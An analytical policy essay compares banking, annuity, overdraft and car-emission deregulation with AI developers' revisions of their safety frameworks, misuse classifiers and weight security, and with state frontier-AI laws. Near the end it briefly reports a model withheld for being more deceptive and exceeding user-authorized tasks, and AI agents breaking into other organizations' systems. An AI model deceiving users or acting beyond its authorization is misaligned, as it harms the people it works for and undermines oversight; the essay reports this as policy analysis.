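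All of this probably still would not have been enough. The Fed's figures imply that SVB would have needed about $80 billion in liquid assets, little more than half of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw over two days. SVB's capital ratio, at 10.4%, would still have been slightly above the average for large banks. The old rules would not have counted losses on bonds that SVB intended to keep, and those bonds made up 78% of its securities.

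The Virginia Bankers Association adds that the stress tests used broad economic scenarios and might have missed a danger specific to one bank, and that the 2018 law still required a bank of SVB's size to have a chief risk officer. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes the Fed's claim that the 2018 reform was to blame and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own tightening. Some of the old rules would have applied to SVB only because its foreign business exceeded $10 billion, and SVB might have avoided them by keeping that business smaller.

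The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concedes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure," but says they would probably have made SVB more resilient. Comparing the old requirements with the size of the run doesn't show whether they would have prevented it, because a bank with more liquid assets might not have had to sell bonds at a loss, and the announcement of that sale frightened SVB's customers. The disagreement is over what SVB would have done differently between 2019 and 2022, which its actual balance sheet can't show.

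### Disagreement about the supervisors

Later reviews put less blame on the rollback. The Fed's inspector general concluded in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that supervision had not evolved with the bank's risks. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), read the review as blaming the regulatory changes for less intense supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and as not blaming a softer culture at the Fed. But the changes delayed closer supervision by three years, and SVB was in that range for most of that time.

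In 2026, the Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to review SVB's failure again. The firm's first findings, published in September, blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes these findings as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. A second report on 30 November drew on new interviews and described recurring problems that were not limited to particular officials or policies, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese news item.

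The reviewer's independence is also in dispute. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that Starling appeared closely connected to Randal Quarles, the Fed official who designed the 2019 changes. The firm plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

Starling and the Fed's own reviewers agree that supervisors hesitated and differ mainly on why. The Federal Reserve notes that reviews after the 2008 crisis had also found supervisors who identified problems but did not always demand quick action, so the 2018 rollback can't be the whole explanation. But a longstanding culture of caution doesn't explain why supervisors spent fewer hours on SVB after 2017, when the bank was growing.

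### What happens when only the examiner changes

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) offers much better evidence of how much supervision matters in general than a single failure can. Many American banks have state charters and are examined every 12 or 18 months, with state and federal examiners alternating on a schedule fixed by law. The written rules and the rating scale stay the same, and the bank can't choose who comes next. The economists could therefore compare each bank with itself under stricter and more lenient examiners.

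American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes a study of examinations conducted between 1996 and 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital relative to their risks, and lower profits under federal examiners. Reported bad loans probably rose because the stricter examiners made banks admit that existing loans would not be repaid, rather than because banks lent more recklessly. The higher capital ratios suggest that banks also became more cautious, although a bank can raise its ratio without changing much else.

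In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks failed more often and repaid less government aid where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within each bank, because states differ in many other ways. In the 2012 draft, the economists suggested that industry influence over regulators accounted for some of the leniency. In the published version, they found no support for self-interest as a cause, such as examiners hoping for jobs at banks, and pointed instead to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, differences in resources.

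Each handover from a federal to a state examiner is a small, temporary loosening of supervision with no change in the rules. A bank knows that the stricter federal examiner will be back in a year or so, so it has little reason to dismantle its risk department. A loosening that banks expected to last might therefore have larger effects than the study found.

AI developers are due to hire external auditors, and their choice of auditor may matter as much as the standard the auditor applies. In the study, two sets of government examiners applied the same rating scale very differently. The banks could not choose their examiners, but a developer that hires its own auditor could look for a lenient one.

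### Annuity sales before the fiduciary rule

In April 2015, the Labor Department proposed making brokers who advise on retirement savings act as fiduciaries, which would require them to put the customer's interests first. The proposal threatened a profitable business in variable annuities, retirement products that combine investment funds with insurance. Insurers usually pay brokers a higher commission for selling a more expensive annuity. For the buyer, $100,000 that grows by 5% a year becomes about $265,000 after 20 years, but an extra annual fee of one percentage point would reduce that to about $219,000.

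Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that annuity sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. They then examined what happened after the Obama-era fiduciary rule was proposed. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, while sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Egan and colleagues also found that insurers made low-expense products relatively more available.

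Brokers and insurers changed what they sold while the rule was still a proposal, since the Labor Department did not complete it until April 2016. A general market decline can't explain the whole fall, because sales of high-expense products dropped far more than sales of other products. The three economists also estimated that investors were better off overall.

The Trump administration began to weaken the rule before it took effect in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018. The comparison of sales ended two years before the ruling, so it doesn't show whether brokers went back to selling expensive annuities afterward. Cheaper annuities might have stayed on the market while sales of them fell. An insurer that has already designed a cheaper annuity can keep offering it at little cost, but a broker who earns more from an expensive one regains a reason to recommend it as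 soon as the duty disappears.

Brokers also could not expect to stay free of a new rule for long. In April 2018, a month after the ruling, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed its own standard, Regulation Best Interest, which applied from June 2020. ThinkAdvisor's *The Fiduciary Rule Was Great for Variable Annuity Buyers* (2020) describes state insurance regulators and the Labor Department both coming to support that standard. If brokers kept selling cheaper annuities after 2018, they may simply have been preparing for the next rule.

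Sales records from between the court's ruling and June 2020 would be the best evidence. Some states already held brokers to a fiduciary standard under their own case law, so an economist could check whether sales of expensive annuities recovered more in states without one. If they did, the federal rule had been restraining brokers, and the state standards continued to restrain them after the ruling.

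### Overdraft fees before and after the cap

A bank charges an overdraft fee when it covers a payment larger than the customer's balance. Large American banks typically charged about $35 each time. In December 2021, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was criticizing banks for relying on these fees, Capital One announced it would end them. Citigroup also ended its fees in 2022, and Bank of America cut its fee from $35 to $10. Other banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, kept their fees at roughly the same level but gave customers more time or leeway to avoid them. According to the CFPB, banks' revenue from overdrafts and bounced payments fell from about $12 billion in 2019 to $5.8 billion in 2023.

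The CFPB did not propose a cap on overdraft fees until January 2024. The final rule, issued that December, would have given banks with more than $10 billion in assets a choice between charging $5, charging only enough to cover their costs, and treating overdrafts like other loans. It was due to take effect in October 2025, but Congress voted to overturn it, and President Trump signed the repeal that May. Under the law Congress used, the CFPB can't issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so banks had good reason to think a federal cap would not return soon.

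Banks cut their fees sharply before the cap, and the cuts lasted at least through 2023 without one. Banks may have acted partly to avoid a rule, as Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict, but they also faced online competitors that charged no overdraft fees. The revenue figures stop in 2023, so they can't show whether banks raised their fees after Congress removed the threat of a cap.

Larger banks report their overdraft revenue to regulators every quarter, so economists can test this. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets would have been exempt from the cap, so economists can compare banks just above and just below that size. If those just above it raised their fees more after May 2025, the threat of the cap had probably been keeping their fees down. If neither group raised fees, competition or customers' expectations would better explain why fees stayed down.

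### Comparing hidden and visible safeguards

Lower overdraft fees lasted for at least a year or two without a rule, while SVB's controls, which outsiders could not see, deteriorated even as its supervision became stricter. This fits the prediction that companies take better care of what outsiders can see, but the support is weak because it compares figures for an industry with evidence from one unusually badly run bank. The evidence here does not show whether the improvement in annuities outlasted the rule.

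The effect of a safeguard's visibility is also hard to separate from the effect of competition. Customers pay overdraft fees themselves and can move to a bank that doesn't charge them, so laxer rivals are not the main threat to a bank that cuts its fee. A hedge against rising interest rates attracts few customers, and a rival without one may report higher profits for years. Annuities fall in between, because they are sold openly but buyers find it hard to judge what they cost. Even a visible commitment may not last, as when large American banks openly left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate group.

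A better test would follow hidden and visible safeguards at the same banks. The 2018 law freed some banks from the stricter standards and left them in place for the largest ones. Using the Fed's confidential records, economists could track hedges, breaches of internal limits and the number of risk staff at both groups from about 2015, and compare them with the banks' fees. If the hidden safeguards weakened more at the banks the law had freed, while fees moved similarly at both groups, visibility would be a much more convincing explanation. Economists would have to follow the banks through 2023 to find out whether the weaker controls did any harm.

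Those records would be useful only if supervisors notice things that investors miss. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) write that there is little direct evidence on whether supervisors do, even though US regulators spend billions of dollars a year on confidential supervision.

Comparing safeguards before and after a rollback would be harder for AI developers than for banks, because developers could cut testing staff or revise a safety framework without announcing it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve had years of files on the bank to review. External auditors would have to start recording AI developers' staff numbers and filter settings before a rollback so that anyone could measure what changed afterward.

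## What AI developers changed, and whether politics explains it

Power plant owners kept the scrubbers they had paid for, but some stopped running controls that needed a constant supply of chemicals. If AI developers behave similarly, a rollback most endangers safeguards that cost money to keep running and those not yet built.

### What each safeguard costs to keep

A misuse filter is the AI safeguard most like low-sulfur coal, because a company keeps paying for it as long as it is in use. Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, are smaller models that use computing power in every conversation they check. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. By January 2026, they had cut the extra computing to about 1%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on answering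 customers, not counting the filter, would save $237 million by switching off the first version but about $10 million by switching off the second. Engineers can therefore protect a safeguard from a rollback by making it cheaper.

Testing takes time as well as money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates automated tests, which the company can rerun on each new model, from "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and experts' attempts to misuse a model. Once a company has built an automated test, dropping it saves little. A deep dive can delay a release, so much of its cost is the sales lost to laxer rivals (M in the earlier inequality). In October 2024, Anthropic changed the interval between its full rounds of tests from three months to six. In the policy's online version history, Anthropic (2026) explains that the latest round had been three days late and that a longer interval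 would avoid rushed work.

Developers also have to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who has them can run the model without any filter. Anthropic's 2024 plans include requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and sweeping offices for listening devices. Most of the expense of redesigning systems so that no one can reach the weights alone comes at the start. The sweeps are an ongoing cost, as are the salaries of security staff and of the people who review what the filters catch.

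No developer has protection against the most capable government hackers. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A developer that doubts a law will ever require such protection has the same reason to wait that the plant owners in Dorsey's study had with scrubbers.

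### How far companies had met their 2023 pledges

Companies had an uneven record on their White House pledges even before the rollback. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no criteria and checked them against public evidence from each of the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Companies met 53% of the criteria on average, and the seven original signatories averaged 69%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the original seven, met 13%.

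Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on labeling AI-generated sound and images, where the average was 84% among the eight companies whose models produce either. This fits the prediction that companies take better care of safeguards outsiders can see, but the method exaggerates the difference. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies disclosed, and a company can have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

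The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so the low scores can't be a reaction to the revocation. They are more useful as a baseline for later years. As Wang and colleagues note, no one canceled the pledges when the order was revoked, so researchers could ask the same 30 questions about 2025 and 2026.

### Most changed commitments became weaker

Researchers have done more to track what developers promise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 of their revisions.

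Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material because it weakens the commitment, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Meta made a material change in April 2026, when it replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if protections reduce the risk.

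Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. They loosened 75% of these by weakening them, removing them, or moving them to another document or into nonbinding advice. They also expanded what the frameworks cover by adding 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. When these additions are counted, changes that loosened existing commitments make up slightly less than half of all material changes.

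Developers usually publish some account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that fail this test. Some accounts mention a group of commitments without explaining what happened to them, for example by announcing that the company has "adjusted" its review schedule. These partly announced changes count as silent in the strict version of the rate but not in the lenient one.

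The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes and only partly announced another 134. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252 of 392), while the lenient rate counts only the omitted changes and is 30% (118 of 392). Both rates exclude xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of them.

By the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies were therefore about equally likely to omit either kind of change altogether, but more likely to be vague about weakened commitments. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be most interested in the new features.

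In January 2026, a California law began requiring large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. The strict rate of silence was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign that silence became less common.

Zhu's method has some weaknesses. A Claude model first classified the changes, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed many of the results and had other Claude models repeat the work, but no second person classified the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less well on whether a company had fully or only partly announced the change. The study also covers only what companies promise, and its counts give every commitment equal weight, so dropping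 a promise to pause development counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

### OpenAI allows for a careless rival

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The most disputed addition concerns what happens if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It also has to

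- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledge publicly that it is making the change, and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

The reasoning is that a filter prevents less harm if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But OpenAI makes the first judgment itself, and the last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

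OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion, such as the mass production of propaganda, as a danger to test for before release. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that the company would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. The company decided, too, that versions adapted from a model it had already judged safe enough would not ordinarily need additional safety measures. According to Zhu, OpenAI left this decision out of its list of 12 changes. OpenAI strengthened some practices by tracking whether models could speed up AI research and introducing reports on whether its safeguards were adequate. Zhu judged that OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed.

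Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided. Some praised the clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see an update but thought the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, concluded from the clause about rivals that competitive pressure drove OpenAI's decisions. A safety researcher outside the company defended the change on persuasion, which is hard to test for before release.

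OpenAI gave only non-political reasons for the revision. It said it expected more dangerous models, needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and had learned from experience. It also mentioned the growing number of companies building frontier models.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for them. Anthropic began to soften this commitment in October 2024. In a passage that Zhu matched to the original commitment, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Anthropic didn't mention this change in its account of the revision. Other parts of the policy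 still provided for a pause.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment and gave three reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate." The third was that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

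Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection of model weights against government hackers to the industry recommendations. It would still delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Similarly, the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race can take precautions only when it is well ahead.

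Anthropic also made new commitments. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts have to review a report if it covers a model of the kind just described and the public version leaves out important information. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress on them.

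Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. It also quotes an employee, Evan Hubinger, who had told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." Still, thezvi thinks it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later.

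In Anthropic's defense, its old policy always allowed exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces an escape clause back to 2023. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics reply that Anthropic could still loosen its rules only in response to another developer's actions, whereas now it can be the first to cross the threshold.

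Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argued that a company that knows too little to choose binding commitments well may regret them. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They disliked the revision at first and became more positive as they studied it. But they think if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

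Anthropic withdrew a promise to build much more expensive safeguards later or else stop, but Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing protection. The company says it had put its current filters and security in place "at reasonable costs," and it promised to maintain or improve them. The universities that withdrew promised raises in 2016 made a similar choice, while employers that had already raised salaries mostly kept paying the higher salaries.

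### Do the dates fit?

If developers weakened their frameworks because they expected less regulation, most of the weakening should have come after the politics changed. The table lists political events alongside the main framework revisions. The percentages, from Zhu, are the share of materially changed commitments that became weaker, excluding new commitments.

| Date | Politics | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
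| July 2023 | Companies make pledges at the White House | |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his order on AI | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic: 82% of 57 changes |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | |
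| February 2025 | | Seven developers publish their first frameworks |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI: 94% of 32 |
| July 2025 | White House publishes its AI Action Plan | |
| August 2025 | | xAI: 63% of 27 |
| September 2025 | California enacts a law on frontier AI | Google DeepMind: 74% of 23 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | xAI: 25% of 4 |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | |
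| February 2026 | | Microsoft: 69% of 13; Anthropic: 93% of 60 |
| March 2026 | White House urges Congress to override state laws | |
| April 2026 | Administration's tone on AI risk changes | Meta: 46% of 24; Google DeepMind: 38% of 16 |
| June 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary federal reviews | xAI: 71% of 34 |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Naver: 73% of 15 |

The dates only modestly support the expected-law view. The two revisions that weakened the largest shares of the commitments they changed, OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, both came after Trump took office. But weakening clearly began before the federal rollback. In October 2024, when Biden was president and his order was in force, Anthropic weakened 82% of the commitments it changed, compared with about 73% for all revisions since January 2025 combined. One earlier revision is a poor baseline, though.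 Anthropic may also have already thought regulation less likely, because California's governor had vetoed a bill on the largest AI models two weeks before that revision.

The seven frameworks published in February 2025 are harder to explain with the expected-law view. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published their first framework, or a draft of one, within a month after Trump revoked the order. Many developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A company that cared only about US federal rules could have let the deadline pass.

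The frameworks also do not show a clear recovery since the administration began to take AI risk more seriously in April 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind published their comparatively mild revisions that month, too soon to be a response. Most of the changes in the two later revisions, by xAI and the South Korean company Naver, again weakened the frameworks.

A stricter law can also lead a company to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Breaking a promise used to risk only embarrassment but can now lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer might advise making the promise vaguer. A legal minimum can also weaken a voluntary commitment, as seems to have happened at Microsoft. The company had promised to discuss improving its framework every six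 months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every 12 months and described the change as aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations.

Anthropic mentioned the political climate when explaining its revision, but the rollback did not remove a penalty for failing to pause, since no US law had ever required it to. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually make other developers adopt similar safeguards, and it lost confidence that this would happen soon. The political change mainly raised M in the inequality, because Anthropic now expected to compete for years against companies that no law would restrain. An expected rollback can therefore weaken a company's commitments even if the rule itself is no threat to that company.

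### Rivals and second thoughts

The view that developers are responding to rivals fits what they changed better than the view that they are responding to expected law fits when they changed it. Three leading developers revised their policies to take more account of what competitors do: Anthropic in October 2024, OpenAI in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025. Anthropic's change came under Biden and the other two under Trump. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. If each developer needs only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, a single careless release can loosen the requirements for all of them.

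These clauses allow a company to lower its safeguards, but it may never do so. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. OpenAI's clause is easier to test because the company must announce when it uses it. A series of such announcements, each following a rival's release, would be strong evidence for the rivals view. Competition can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

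The remaining explanation, which must be partly true, is that developers learned their first commitments were badly written. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy before any company had tried operating under one, and it seems to have had real trouble with ambiguous tests. Learning also explains why Anthropic was already changing its testing schedule in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with politics in Washington.

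But a company that is only correcting mistakes should find some commitments too weak and others too strict. Developers weakened three times as many existing commitments as they strengthened. The evidence doesn't suggest that the first frameworks were too demanding in general. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. These scores measure how much companies promise and how specifically, so a framework with a low score could still contain a few unrealistic promises. It seems less likely that three-quarters of the changes corrected promises that were too ambitious.

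Some changes also don't look like lessons from experience. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped this commitment without explanation. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In September 2025 it removed the dates and the example, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates," though its announcement said it had sharpened its definitions. DeepMind may have found that no one could measure a doubling, but it didn't say so, and outsiders can't tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

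Competition seems to explain the most important revisions better than a fading threat of penalties does. Anthropic's case suggests that politics mattered largely by making competition look permanent. Learning probably explains much of the rest. This judgment rests on 12 revisions and what companies chose to say about them, and companies may find it easier to blame Washington or their rivals than their own wish to sell more.

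### Two models held back

Companies have also shown restraint that no law required. In April 2026, about two months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but found less clear evidence of a practical gain in finding those flaws.

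Fear of federal regulation doesn't explain this decision well, because the administration was playing down AI risks until Mythos appeared. Anthropic's framework doesn't explain it well either. Williams and Freund note that the February revision removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as something the company was assessing, so Anthropic held back a model over a danger that its framework no longer mentioned. Anthropic may have acted on conviction, but it also had reason to worry about how customers and courts would respond if criminals used Claude to attack hospitals or banks.

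OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized. The prospect of new laws is a more plausible motive here than in Anthropic's case, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems and members of Congress were already proposing strict bills. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

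Both delays were short. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The two cases show that developers will give up some sales for safety without a legal order, but not that they would accept a year's delay, the sort of sacrifice Anthropic's old pause commitment might have required.

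### What would separate the explanations

The coming year could be a better test, because by December 2026 developers had reason to expect stricter rules. If developers base their commitments on the laws they expect, they should strengthen their frameworks in 2027 as the bills in Congress advance, and weaken them again if the bills fail. If competition matters more, revisions should follow competitors' releases, and the commitments that delay a release or drive away customers should weaken most. If companies are mainly revising their frameworks as they learn, changes should follow test results, strengthen some commitments and weaken others, and look similar at companies with different competitors.

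Publication dates are a crude guide to whether politics prompted a change, since a company may work on a revision for months. Internal drafts would show whether Anthropic decided to drop its pause commitment before or after Trump's order against state AI laws. If auditors also recorded staff numbers, filter settings and the days spent testing each model, researchers could check whether developers cut running costs first, as some power plant owners did.

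Comparing documents within one company could also help. Since December 2025, Anthropic has kept a compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its voluntary policy. If the law keeps companies from weakening their commitments, the framework should weaken less than the policy. Zhu found that Anthropic had published a list of changes to the framework but had withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosts it, so outsiders can't yet make the comparison.

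## Whether other governments, courts and customers fill the gap

American carmakers have much longer experience than AI developers with a state that regulates while the federal government relaxes its rules. The state's rules filled the gap for several years and then were challenged.

### California and the carmakers

The Clean Air Act lets California set its own emission standards for new cars if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may adopt California's standards. About a dozen had done so by 2019. Together with California, they accounted for more than a third of new car sales.

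In July 2019, while the Trump administration was preparing to weaken federal vehicle emissions standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made a deal with California. They agreed to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by 3.7% a year through model year 2026. The Obama administration's rules had required nearly 5% a year, and the rule the Trump administration completed in 2020 required 1.5%. The four companies also promised not to challenge California's authority. In return, they got a single standard for the whole country and some protection if a later president brought strict rules back.

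The federal government revoked California's waiver in September 2019. The Justice Department also investigated whether the four companies had broken antitrust law by joining the arrangement, but dropped the investigation a few months later. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. In response, California said its agencies would stop buying cars from companies that didn't recognize its authority.

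General Motors abandoned the lawsuit within three weeks of Joe Biden's election in November 2020, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed in February 2021, a year before the EPA restored the waiver. These companies changed sides because they expected the rules to change, as the expected-law view predicts. The four that signed in 2019 are better evidence for backstops, because they accepted stricter limits while federal policy was moving the other way.

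California later adopted a much tougher rule requiring 35% of a company's new cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026. In May 2025, after lobbying by General Motors and others, Congress voted to cancel the waiver for this rule. Trump signed the measure in June, and California and ten other states sued. Congress also abolished the fines for missing federal fuel economy standards and ended a $7,500 tax credit for electric car buyers.

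Carmakers then cut back. General Motors took a $1.6 billion charge on its electric car plans in October 2025, citing both the weaker emission rules and the lost tax credit. In December, Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges and stopped making its all-electric pickup truck. Electric cars were also selling worse than both companies had hoped, so these decisions don't show how much of the cutback came from losing California's rule. Ford's 2019 agreement offered little protection because it ended with model year 2026.

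Makers of heavy trucks had signed a stronger agreement in 2023, promising to follow California's truck standards regardless of any challenge to the state's authority. After Congress canceled the waivers for trucks as well, four of them sued California in August 2025 to get out of the agreement.

### What binds AI developers outside federal law

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only California's was in force in December 2026. The law, SB 53, mainly covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they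 release a model, and they may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act was at first quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, and signed the final version in March 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect," in which other states copy California. Illinois followed in July and was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table draws on Davis Polk, Latham & Watkins and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

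| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

All three laws specify which subjects a developer's framework must cover, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous, but let the developer decide what to promise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, defends this approach, treating mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings notes that much of California's law codifies what major companies already claimed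 to do, which holds competitors to the same requirements. The law reduces M in the earlier inequality, because a rival can no longer gain by publishing nothing.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a developer can lawfully weaken its framework if it explains the change within a month, though the law still punishes it for breaking the promises currently in force. Zhu, who counted silent changes, found no sign that even the explanations had improved since the law took effect.

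SB 53 has other gaps. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone does not usually count as a critical safety incident. It would count if the damage exceeded $1 billion, or if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law's threshold of 10^26 computing operations may be a bigger problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the state should change its threshold.

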